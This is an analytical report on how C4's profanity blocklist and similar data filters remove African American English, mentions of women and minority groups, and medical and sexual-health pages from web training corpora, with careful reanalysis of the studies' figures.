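C4's word filter very probably removed African American English (AAE) at a much higher rate than other English, but the 42% removal rate is only a rough estimate. The estimate relies on labels from a model trained on tweets. When AAE speakers read some of the web pages that the model had labeled AAE, they found features of AAE in fewer than half. Only about 0.11% of pages carried the AAE label before the filter ran, so the filter is not the main reason AAE is rare in C4.

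### How the dialect model works

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, describe the model behind the figure. They wanted to find AAE on Twitter without choosing keywords in advance. Few users state their race, so they started from location:

1. They collected 59.2 million public tweets from 2013 that recorded where in the United States the sender was. To concentrate on casual conversation, they left out retweets, tweets with links, and accounts with 1,000 or more followers.
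2. They looked up the census block group for each tweet, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and noted what percentages of the residents were Black, white, Hispanic and Asian. They averaged these percentages over each user's tweets.
3. They trained a model with four categories of language, one for each group. A category consists of a probability for each of about 190,000 words. The model starts from the assumption that users draw on the four categories in roughly the proportions of their neighborhood, then adjusts this to fit the words they actually use. It can therefore assign a tweet from a mostly Black neighborhood to the White-aligned category.

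The model can also score a new text without knowing its location. For each word, it estimates the probability that the word came from the AAE category, taking the other words in the text into account. The text's AAE score is the average of these probabilities:

AAE score = (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₜ) / *t*

Here *t* is the number of words, and each *q* is the probability for one word. The scores for the four categories add up to 1. Dodge and colleagues labeled each C4 page with its highest-scoring category.

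The model does fairly well on tweets. Blodgett and colleagues took 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "sholl" for "sure" and "talmbout" for "talking about", and found that the model associated 30 of them with the AAE category. They also found that three grammatical constructions, including the "be" in "I be tripping", which marks a habitual action, were roughly 9 to 14 times as common among users with high AAE scores as among White-aligned users.

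However, the model learned from neighborhoods, not from people known to speak AAE. Many African Americans do not speak it, and some of its speakers are not African American. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) reports that young people, Black users and Hispanic users were all overrepresented on Twitter in its early years. Some of what the model learned as AAE may therefore be the slang of young Twitter users in 2013.

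### From tweets to web pages

The tweets in these tests averaged about nine words, while the pages that survived C4's word filter averaged about 430 tokens. A short text can get an extreme score from very little evidence. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) lists a tweet consisting only of "Smh" ("shaking my head") with an AAE score of 0.90. A long page mixes a few such expressions with hundreds of ordinary words, so high scores are rare.

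*Data Caricatures* repeated the analysis of C4 with the same model, and its counts show that most of the labels are weak. The model labeled 280,604 pages in C4 as AAE, but only about 60,000 of them, roughly a fifth, had an AAE score of at least 0.5. A page gets the label of whichever of the four categories scores highest, so a score just above 0.25 can be enough. Studies of tweets commonly require a score of 0.8, which only 1,042 of C4's 365 million pages reach.

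The labels also miss some AAE. Each page gets only one label, so if a news article in mainstream English has a long discussion in AAE underneath it, the label may well reflect only the article.

The two studies also disagree about the removal rate. *Data Caricatures* counted 447,032 AAE pages in C4 without the blocklist. With the blocklist, the count falls to 280,604, a loss of 37% compared with the other study's 42%. It is unclear why the same model gave different results, but even the lower rate is about six times the 6.2% that Dodge and colleagues found for White-aligned English.

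Page length probably doesn't explain this gap. The word filter removes long pages more often, but pages with high AAE scores tend to be short. In RedPajama-v2, another web corpus, pages scoring at least 0.8 for AAE averaged about two thirds the length of pages scoring that high for White-aligned English.

### Do listed words create the label?

A more serious concern is that some blocked words may cause a page to be labeled AAE. The listed variant of the n-word, for example, is common in AAE, so it both raises a page's AAE score and gets the page deleted. If it raises the score enough to put pages by other writers into the AAE category, that category will contain many pages that the filter is certain to delete, and the measured removal rate for AAE will be too high.

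Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used the same dialect model to sort Twitter users. The n-word variant appeared in about 2.25% of tweets by users with high AAE scores and 0.15% of those by White-aligned users. For "bitch", which is also on C4's list, the figures were 1.7% and 0.5%. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, describe an AAE construction that uses "ass", another listed word, for emphasis.

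Differences like these could produce the whole gap in removal rates. Suppose a page is as long as 46 average tweets, or about 430 words, and uses the n-word variant as often as the tweets do. The chance that it contains the word at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0225)^46 ≈ 65%

for AAE, and about 7% for White-aligned English. Listed words cluster on real pages, so these are not estimates for C4. They show only that a single entry on the list could have a very large effect.

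Such an effect would make the measurement wrong only for pages whose label would change without the word. If people who write AAE use a listed word more often, the filter does delete more of their writing.

The AAE score is an average over words, so one word has little influence on a long page. A single word can directly add at most about 0.1 to the score of a ten-word tweet, but only about 0.002 to that of a 430-word page, which would change the label only if two categories were almost tied. Shifting the page's score by 0.05 would take more than 20 uses of the word. The problem is probably small for ordinary pages with one listed word, and larger for song lyrics or pages full of pornographic search terms.

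A researcher could check this by deleting the listed words from every page, scoring the pages again and counting how many labels change. Neither study of C4 reports doing so. *Data Caricatures* offers a partial check based on grammar. Its team used a program that detects 17 grammatical features of AAE, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home". All 17 became less frequent after the pages containing listed words were deleted. If slurs alone had put many of those pages into the AAE category, deleting them should have made AAE grammar more common among the rest.

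Page length could account for some of that drop, since long pages have more room for any feature and the filter is more likely to remove them. But page length does not easily explain why some features fell much more than others. Leaving out "is" was the most common feature before the filter and far less common afterward, which suggests that the filter removed pages with a lot of AAE grammar.

Tweets by users who stated their own race also provide indirect support. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues) found that models trained to detect offensive language were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in AAE, or tweets by self-identified African Americans, as other tweets. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar model on tweets by users who had given their race in a survey. The model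 flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American users and 7.2% of those by white users. These models are not word lists, but the similar results for dialect and stated race suggest that the dialect model picks up a real difference between groups of writers, at least on Twitter.

### What AAE speakers found on the pages

*Data Caricatures* also contains the closest thing to a validation of the model on web pages. Three AAE speakers with a background in linguistics checked 1,054 texts from the two versions of C4 for any identifiable feature of AAE. All the texts had AAE scores of at least 0.5.

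| AAE score from the model | Pages in this range | Judged to contain AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

This is a poor result for the model, because the share should rise with the score but falls instead. Many of the mislabeled pages were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne, and one was in Hawaiian Creole. The readers' judgments seem dependable, since they matched one another well (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the readers saw no pages with scores below 0.5, where most of the labeled pages are.

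With this much mislabeling, the measured removal rate may be too low for AAE. The readers' judgments suggest this, because they found AAE more often among the removed pages than among the surviving ones. Suppose the model labels 1,000 pages AAE, 400 of them really contain it, and the filter removes 370 of the 1,000. If AAE is equally common among removed and surviving pages, the filter has removed 148 of the 400, or 37%. If half of the removed pages contain it, the filter has removed 185 of the 400, or 46%.

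The readers' judgments may be biased too, because every removed page contains a listed word and readers may take the n-word variant as a sign of AAE, just as the model does. Their judgments also don't show how much AAE there is on pages with a different label. They therefore make a large disparity more believable but don't give a better estimate of its size.

The readers thought that 51% of the texts with AAE features that remained in C4 were unlikely to be by native speakers. Most of these looked machine-generated. Others were posts by companies imitating AAE to sell something, or forum posts that exaggerated it. Some of the 51% may be genuine, because readers can be too suspicious. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, annotators judged 21% of AAE texts by human writers to be unnatural or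 probably not written by a human.

Song lyrics are another large source. About 12% of the AAE-labeled pages in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with a collection of hip-hop lyrics, compared with nearly 15% in C4 without the blocklist. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because lyrics spelled differently may not match. Lyrics are a real use of AAE, but a model that learned the dialect mainly from them would miss much of how its speakers talk.

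The readers also judged that 24.5% of the AAE texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a language model to produce. Both figures were higher in the version without the blocklist, so the filter removed some text that AAE speakers objected to. Many of the objectionable texts left in C4 contained listed words with altered spellings or asterisks.

These two percentages are much less reliable than the judgments about dialect. Agreement on what was inappropriate was slight (a kappa of 0.19), and agreement on stereotypes was no better than chance. The researchers deliberately left both terms undefined to capture personal views, and they calculated agreement from only about 14 shared texts on average. Still, it would be a mistake to treat every deleted AAE page as a loss to AAE speakers, or every surviving one as a fair sample of their language.

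### Why AAE would be rare without the word list

According to the counts in *Data Caricatures*, C4 has only 1.6 times as many AAE pages without the blocklist as with it. Even the version without the blocklist would need nearly nine times as many such pages for AAE to make up 1% of C4.

Other corpora are similar. *Data Caricatures* covers twelve, counting C4 once, and labels pages the same way in each. For the four largest, the team examined a sample.

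| Corpus | Pages examined | Pages labeled AAE |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 176 million | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 395 million | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 0.08% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 165 million | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 38 million | 0.03% |
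| Olmo-mix (sample) | 238 million | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 105 million | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

Some of these figures are doubtful. The study's page counts imply about 0.39% for the RedPajama-v2 sample and 0.13% for Olmo-mix, well above the percentages it reports. The figure for RedPajama is also surprisingly low, since its builders included C4 among their sources. All the percentages depend on a label that is often wrong. But no plausible correction would make AAE common. C4 is in the middle of the table even with its word filter, and FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, has by far the smallest share.

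Some AAE may disappear before a word list is applied, because language detectors can fail to recognize it as English. Blodgett and colleagues tested a popular detector, langid.py, on tweets from 2014. It recognized 96.8% of tweets with high White-aligned scores as English, but only 80.1% of those with high AAE scores. C4 used a different detector, and longer texts are easier to identify, so it may have lost much less AAE this way. Comparing the two versions of C4 cannot reveal this loss, because the detector had screened both.

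Newer filters may add to the problem. *Data Caricatures* used pages from RedPajama-v2 to test 16 trained filters, including language detectors, toxicity classifiers and quality filters, which look for text that resembles sources chosen as good examples. Thirteen scored AAE pages lower on average than White-aligned ones, which makes the AAE pages more likely to be removed. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, even though Wikipedia is written in mainstream English.

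This test compared average scores, so it doesn't show how many pages each filter would delete at a threshold used in practice. It also used pages with AAE scores of at least 0.8, but in C4 the readers had found AAE features in fewer than a third of the pages scoring that high. Some filters may therefore have been giving low scores to lists of search terms, which a quality filter should do.

A further test avoided this difficulty by using text from known sources: transcripts of conversations with AAE speakers, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts, the most natural AAE of the three, higher than both other sources, and 12 scored tweets higher than lyrics. But such transcripts are scarce online, and the researchers suggest that where a corpus's text comes from may matter more for AAE than how its builders filter it.

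## Whose names and identities are removed from newer web text?

In web text from 2024, C4's word list removes mentions of famous women almost twice as often as mentions of famous men. Pornography probably explains part of the difference, but the published figures don't show how much. In another test, the list flagged 77% of sentences about transgender people, 49% of those about cisgender (not transgender) people and 99% of those about Central Americans. These rates are far too high to be removal rates for ordinary web text.

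### Using names to identify gender and origin

Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for words such as "lesbian" and "gay". Most sentences about a person contain no such label, but many contain a name, and if the person is famous, a database can supply their gender and birthplace. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, used names in this way to compare seven filters, after surveying 55 technical reports to see which filters model builders use. The comparison had four steps:

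1. They drew five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl. According to Vaughan (2024), in *August 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available*, that crawl contains 2.3 billion pages in 90,000 files. Each sample used 20 of the files, or roughly 500,000 pages, of which about 103,000 were in English and long enough to keep.
2. A program picked out personal names and looked them up on Wikipedia. It kept a name only if it closely matched the title of an article and the person appeared in a set of 10.8 million people drawn from Wikidata, the database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia.
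3. They sorted the people into four groups by gender and by origin, Western or post-colonial. The post-colonial groups include some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.
4. They ran each filter on the text around the names and counted the mentions it would remove.

An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions: 85,276 of Western men, 15,272 of post-colonial men, 22,185 of Western women and 5,292 of post-colonial women. Women accounted for about 21% of mentions before filtering.

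Two of the seven filters are word lists: Shutterstock's LDNOOBW and a shortened version of Hatebase, a list of hate-speech terms. Three are toxicity classifiers: Google's Perspective, a small FastText model used on the Dolma corpus, and profanity-check, used on The Pile. The last two are quality filters, which Stranisci and Hardmeier trained to tell good text from random web pages. One used Wikipedia as its example of good text, and the other used OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

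| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDNOOBW list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality filter (OpenWebText) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

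Across Western and post-colonial people combined, the LDNOOBW list removed about 4.0% of the mentions of women and 2.2% of the mentions of men. It removed mentions of Western people more often than mentions of post-colonial people of the same gender. Hatebase removed mentions of post-colonial people more often, perhaps because it concentrates on race. Its most frequent matches included "slave" and "blacks", but also "married to", which would remove a line from almost any biography.

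The toxicity classifiers removed far less, but two of them removed men and women at more unequal rates than the list did. Profanity-check removed mentions of Western women at more than four times the rate for Western men, compared with 1.8 times for the LDNOOBW list. Perspective shows hardly any gap, but it removed so little that its figure for post-colonial women represents about six mentions per sample, too few to support any conclusion.

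Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically increase the underrepresentation of women. In their figures, the word list does lower women's share of all mentions, but only from 21.5% to 21.2%. Women were already scarce in the sample, partly because Wikipedia has articles on many more men.

The quality filters changed the balance more, and in women's favor. The OpenWebText filter would raise women's share to almost 25% by removing 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women. But it was poor at filtering out harmful text, keeping 69% of the sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences.

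### How far does pornography explain the gap?

The words that the LDNOOBW list matched most often were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Stranisci and Hardmeier take these as a sign that the list targets pornography, but "dick" is also a man's name. Their test used only text that names somebody, so it probably included many men called Dick. If the matching ignored capitalization, as C4's did, every sentence containing the name of Dick Cheney, the former US vice president, would match.

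This would inflate the removal rate for Western men in particular, and so hide part of the gender gap. If the name explained the whole difference between Western men (2.3%) and post-colonial men (1.6%), it would account for about 600 mentions in each sample. Without those mentions, the list would remove Western women at 2.6 times the rate of Western men instead of 1.8 times.

Wikidata also records people's occupations. Stranisci and Hardmeier ranked the occupations of the people mentioned, once for the whole sample and once for the mentions that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed.

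| Group | Most often removed | Most often mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Western men | actor, writer, film actor, politician, television actor | writer, politician, actor, film actor, television actor |
| Post-colonial men | politician, actor, singer, writer, film actor | politician, actor, writer, television actor, singer |
| Western women | pornographic actor, actor, film actor, film director, television actor | actor, film actor, singer, television actor, writer |
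| Post-colonial women | actor, film actor, singer, model, writer | actor, politician, writer, film actor, singer |

The men the filters removed had much the same occupations as men in the sample generally. Among the Western women removed, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which is not among the five most common in the sample. This ranking combines five filters but mostly reflects the LDNOOBW list, which accounted for more than 60% of their removals of Western women (counting each filter's removals separately).

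The ranking of occupations doesn't include counts, so it can't show whether performers explain the whole gap. In an average sample, the list removed about 930 mentions of Western women. At the rate for Western men, it would have removed about 510. If the list removed every mention of a performer, performers would have to make up about 430 of the 930, or a little under half, to explain the whole difference. An occupation can rank first with a much smaller share. But Wikidata can list several occupations for one person, so some of the removed "actors" and "film directors" may be performers too.

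The figures for post-colonial women suggest that pornographic performers do not fully explain the gap between women and men. The list removed post-colonial women almost twice as often as post-colonial men, a relative gap as large as the one among Westerners. Yet "pornographic actor" is not among these women's five most-removed occupations, while "model" is. Celebrity gossip and film reviews may account for some of the gap, since they discuss actresses' nude scenes and sex lives more than actors'. Wikidata may also describe some pornographic performers only as models or actors.

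Even an exact count of performers would not show how many removals were mistakes. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing text about performers is not necessarily bad. The list is meant to remove captions advertising pornographic videos, and deleting one hardly harms the woman it names. Deleting a news report about a performer's lawsuit, however, would be a mistake. Someone would have to read a few hundred of the removed sentences to separate the mistakes from the intended removals.

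Many people share a name with somebody famous, so the program may also mistake a private person for the celebrity. It misses anyone without a Wikipedia article, and references such as "she" or "the Nigerian students". Stranisci and Hardmeier checked that their five samples contained similar numbers of people from each group, but that doesn't show that the removal rates were equally stable. Names cluster on pages, so one long page about pornographic films could noticeably change the rate for a small group.

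### Transgender people, women and Central Americans

Names are little help in finding text about people who are not famous. The 2026 audit instead used Common Crawl sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin. It tested four filters that it describes as well documented: Shutterstock's LDNOOBW list, Hatebase, the Dolma corpus's filter and HateBERT, a model trained to recognize abusive language. It also tested three guardrails, which are models that screen users' messages to a deployed chatbot and the chatbot's answers: Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

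The table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged. It leaves out HateBERT, which flagged less than 1% for every group.

| Sentences mentioning | LDNOOBW list | Hatebase | Dolma filter | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
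| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Nonbinary people | 66.9% | 5.4% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| East Asians | 82.2% | 3.0% | 31.0% | 51.8% | 59.9% | 82.7% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The audit's rates, such as the 47% of sentences mentioning men that the LDNOOBW list flagged, can't be rates for ordinary web text. The same list removed only 2.3% of the mentions of Western men in the test with names, and 7.3% of whole pages in C4, where a single match anywhere on a page was enough to remove it. The audit's sentences must therefore have come from a part of the web where listed words are much more common, most likely from text that some filter or guardrail had already flagged.

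Systems other than the four filters in the audit may have flagged the sentences. For cisgender people, the rates of those four filters add up to about 77%, so at least 23% of the sentences were not flagged by any of them. With the three guardrails included, the rates add up to more than 100% for every group. This is consistent with each sentence having been flagged by at least one of the seven systems, but doesn't prove it.

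In such a sample, the LDNOOBW list's rate is the share of the flagged text that the list flags, which is a poor guide to how often it flags sentences about a group on the web. Suppose the web has a million sentences about men. The systems together flag 20,000 of them, and the list flags 10,000 of those, so the list's rate is 50% in the sample and 1% on the web. Suppose the web also has 10,000 sentences about transgender people, of which the systems together flag 100 and the list flags 75. The list's rate for these is 75% in the sample but only 0.75% on the web, lower than for men. If the systems instead flagged 1,000 of the 10,000 and the list flagged 750, its rate would still be 75% in the sample but 7.5% on the web.

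The gap between 76.8% and 48.5% therefore shows only that sentences about transgender people in this sample were especially likely to contain a listed word, not that the list removes text about transgender people more often. Pornography is one likely reason. Another is the word "sex", which also occurs in innocent phrases such as "sex reassignment surgery" and "the sex on her birth certificate".

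The list and the guardrails flagged many of the same groups most often. Qwen3Guard is a language model that judges whole sentences, so its agreement with a crude word list may mean that the sentences really were sexual. Alternatively, the guardrails may respond to much the same words as the list does. The audit supports this second explanation, because it found that the systems' decisions were strongly associated with words on blocklists. But that association would also appear if the list and the guardrails were correctly identifying pornography, which is full of such words.

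The systems differed in which groups they flagged most often. Hatebase and the Dolma filter flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people, and Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of nonbinary people less often than mentions of men. Among regional groups, Hatebase flagged mentions of Western Europeans and West Asians most often. Replacing one of these filters with another would change which groups lose text, but might not reduce the total loss.

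The Central American figure probably reflects an oddity of the sample, because a list of 403 mostly sexual words would not match 99.3% of ordinary writing about Guatemala or Panama. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the same sentences, against 26% of those about other regions, while Hatebase found slurs in only 0.2%. This pattern would fit a large batch of near-identical pornographic pages or escort advertisements. The sample must include at least 400 sentences about Central Americans for Hatebase to have flagged 0.2% of them, so it is not tiny, but if those sentences are copies of one advertisement, they are little better as evidence than a single copy. Removing near-duplicates and counting the websites behind the remaining sentences would show whether the result holds.

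### What human readers would have kept

Two interns also read 500 of the audit's sentences and decided which to keep. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. Taken at face value, the filters' precision was 11.5%. In the hand check of C4 by Dodge and colleagues, precision was 78% for pages mentioning "lesbian" and 64% for pages mentioning "gay".

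Much of this difference may come from the audit's sample of 500 sentences, which favored those on which the systems disagreed. Suppose the filters flag 1,000 sentences, of which 800 are plain pornography that every system catches and 200 are borderline. If readers would keep 5% of the pornography and 90% of the borderline sentences, they would keep 22% of everything flagged. They would keep 47.5% of a sample split equally between the two kinds and 90% of a sample of only borderline sentences. The audit's figure could therefore be accurate for disputed sentences but far too high for flagged text in general.

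The interns also applied a different standard from Dodge and colleagues, who asked whether a page was offensive or sexual. The interns weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of losing it. Their reasons for keeping sentences included practical information (76 sentences), political viewpoints (54) and the representation of a group (37). They recommended keeping 22 sentences because removing them would make sex workers less visible. One of these was an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, which Dodge and colleagues would surely have counted as sexual.

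The two readers' agreement score was 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their five main reasons for removing sentences cover 139 cases, or 28% of the sample if no sentence appears twice. That is hard to reconcile with keeping about 90% of the flagged text. Perhaps some sentences were listed under several reasons, or counted as kept when only one reader wanted to keep them.

The 88.5% figure also covers all four filters together, so it is not an estimate for the LDNOOBW list alone. These two readers would probably have overruled the filters on many disputed sentences. The audit describes the reading as a first pass and states that two people cannot represent the range of opinion on what is harmful.

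### From sentences to pages

Both the test with names and the audit applied the list to sentences, whereas C4's filter deleted whole pages. Deleting a page also removes the names in its other sentences, so on the same text it removes at least as many mentions. The 4.2% for Western women is therefore the minimum that C4's rule would have removed from the 2024 sample.

Deleting whole pages instead of sentences could widen or narrow the gap between women and men. A magazine article might mention 39 men and one actress, with the word "nude" in the sentence about her. A filter that works on sentences would remove only the mention of the actress, while C4's filter would delete the whole article, including all 39 mentions of men. If many articles are like this, deleting pages would narrow the gap or even reverse it. A page about a single actress would have the opposite effect, because one listed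 word would remove every mention of her.

C4's punctuation rule may also have removed many mentions of performers before the word list was applied, because video titles and lists of performers seldom end in a period. If so, pornography would explain less of any gender gap in what the word list removed. Researchers could test this by linking the names in both public versions of C4 to Wikidata and comparing the counts.

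## What happens to medical and sexual-health text?

C4's word filter deleted medical and health pages, but the audit that found this did not measure what share was lost. The list includes several ordinary clinical words, so pages on sexual health are probably the worst affected. Models trained without medical text lose most of their medical ability. A word list removes only some of that text, though, and a developer can make up part of the loss from other sources.

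### No removal rate for medical pages

Dodge and colleagues found clusters of removed pages on medicine and health, but they sampled only removed pages. Calculating a removal rate also requires the number of medical pages that the filter kept. If 5% of the 28.6 million removed pages were medical, that would be about 1.4 million pages. If C4 kept 10 million medical pages, the filter would have removed about 12% of all medical pages, well above the 7.3% for pages in general. If C4 kept 30 million, the filter would have removed about 4.5%, which is below the overall rate.

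Later tests of the same list don't show how much medical text it removes, because they didn't sort text by subject. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* sorted sentences by gender and region, and the test with famous names sorted mentions by gender and origin. Using a program to identify medical pages in both public versions of C4 would produce that figure.

### Clinical words on the list

The file *swearWords.json* on GitHub, which has about 340 entries, appears to be an early copy of Shutterstock's list. Whoever posted it gave no source, so the version used for C4 may differ by some words. Most of the entries are slang or pornographic terms, but some are words that doctors and nurses use every day.

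| Kind of page | Listed words it may need |
|---|---|
| Cancer screening | "rectum", "anus", "anal", "fecal", "nipple", "vagina", "vulva" |
| Contraception | "sex", "intercourse", "penis", "vagina", "semen", "ejaculation" |
| Support after sexual assault | "rape", "date rape", "rapist", "incest", "genitals" |

A page on bowel cancer screening usually explains that the test looks for blood in a fecal sample. Because "fecal" is on the blocklist, the filter deletes the whole page, including its advice on who should take the test and what a positive result means. The British spelling "faecal" is not on the list, so the filter keeps a British page about the same test if it also avoids "rectum". The filter matches only exact words, so it also lets "rectal" and "vaginal" through.

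The sentence "A condom keeps semen out of the vagina" contains two words on the blocklist, "semen" and "vagina". A writer could avoid both only by being vaguer about how a condom works. The list does not include "condom", "cervix" or "testicle", so a short page on these subjects may pass the filter.

Blocklists can also remove pages for people who have been sexually assaulted. The largest American organization that works on sexual assault is the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network, whose name contains two listed words. A filter would remove a college health service's whole page for giving the full name when telling readers where to get help.

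Blocking such words did little harm in Shutterstock's search suggestions, but other list makers chose differently. According to its Debian documentation, *Regexp::Common::profanity*, a tool that finds swearing in text, deliberately leaves out correct anatomical terms. A builder who took the same approach would still delete the page about rape, because "rape" is not an anatomical term.

### Internet filters in schools and libraries

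The filters that American schools and libraries installed around 2000 also blocked health pages by mistake. A law passed that year required filters in schools and libraries that received certain federal funds. By late 2002, 73% of schools had them, according to PBS (2002).

Government Technology reported that the Kaiser Family Foundation, which published sexual-health information online, paid $200,000 for a study of how much of its work students and library users could not reach. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues published the results in a medical journal in December 2002 as *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* They imitated teenagers' searches, 24 for health information and six for pornography, and sorted the results by hand or by rule into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 others. They then tested seven filtering products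 on these sites, each at two or three settings.

| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

In a sample of this size, moving from the loosest setting to the strictest would block about 20 more pornographic sites and about 560 more health sites. The choice of product mattered much less than the setting. At the loosest setting, the seven products blocked between 0.6% and 2.3% of health sites. *See No Evil* (2002), KFF's own summary, concluded that filters could block pornography without seriously impeding access to health information, as long as schools and libraries avoided the strictest settings.

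The products blocked sexual-health sites much more often than average. Even at the loosest setting, they blocked about 10% of the health sites found with searches such as "safe sex", "condoms" and "gay", roughly seven times the average. At the strictest setting, they blocked half of the sites on safe sex, according to NetFamilyNews' *Calibrated Internet filtering* (2002). Government Technology's examples of blocked pages include government advice on genital herpes and birth control.

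These percentages cannot be used to estimate the missing figure for C4, because the products blocked sites by category and let each school choose the categories. Some of the 24% may therefore reflect a deliberate choice to block material about sex, rather than a mistake. C4's program had no categories and only one setting, which removed any page containing a listed word. The 2002 results still make it likely that C4's losses were also concentrated in sexual health, since both kinds of filter were aimed largely at pornography.

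The consequences also differ, because a student who can't open a page at school can ask a librarian to unblock it or read it at home, but a model isn't trained on a page that its builder deleted. In both cases, the people who wrote the page are unlikely to find out. Woznicki (2002), in *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information*, reported that organizations posting medical information were usually unaware that filters blocked it. One filter company, N2H2, already let people check whether it blocked a given site. A health organization that thinks to check can now do something similar with the public versions of C4.

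### What a model loses without medical text

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text on purpose. They wanted to know whether filtering could keep a model from learning something dangerous, such as how to make a biological weapon. Their models were too small to show such abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless substitute. They tried to remove medical knowledge while leaving related subjects, especially biology, intact.

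They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, the corpus of educational web pages. For each size, they compared a model trained on the unfiltered text with models trained after one of three kinds of filtering:

- Document filtering deletes every page that a classifier labels as medical.
- Token removal replaces only the medical words and phrases with a placeholder, and keeps the rest of the page.
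- Loss masking leaves the medical words in place for context, but the model does not learn to predict them.

The researchers measured the damage by estimating how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical articles equally well. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the computing power used to train it with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both gaps widened as models got larger.

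After further training to answer multiple-choice questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, and neither method noticeably affected other subjects. Rathi and Radford also gave the models common health questions from the public and had another language model grade the answers. Token filtering made the answers less correct by a factor that the paper gives as 10 in one place and up to 20 in another. Document filtering did less harm but could still cause serious errors. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum*, while the model trained with document filtering blamed *Salmonella*, *E. coli* and fungal toxins.

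Document filtering reduces a model's medical ability less than token filtering does, partly because medical text is scattered across the web. Rathi and Radford's document classifier labeled 18% of pages as medical, but about 77% of all pages contained at least one medical token, so many of the remaining pages still had some medicine in them. Document filtering also removed nonmedical text, which made up about half of the tokens on the deleted pages. When both methods reduced medical ability equally, token filtering did less harm to the model's ability in biology.

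C4's word filter also deletes whole pages, so document filtering is the closer comparison. The experiment gives a rough upper limit for the damage to medicine as a whole, because Rathi and Radford tried to delete every medical page, while a word list deletes only those with a listed word and keeps, for instance, most short pages about asthma or broken bones. The pages a filter misses also matter a lot. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabeled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filtering much less effective. A model trained on C4 should therefore have lost much less general medical ability than their models did.

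That limit does not apply to every medical subject, because a word list may delete most pages on contraception and hardly any on heart disease. Rathi and Radford's experiment can't show how badly a model would then handle sexual and reproductive health. Their definition of medicine excludes pregnancy, childcare, public health and mental illness, so they didn't try to remove some of the pages that a word list is most likely to delete.

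Model size adds further uncertainty. The largest T5 model has 11 billion parameters, about six times as many as the largest model in this experiment. The trend suggests that deleting all medical text would hurt a larger model more, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. But Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. In that case, an imperfect filter like a word list would matter less.

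### What medical web pages add to training

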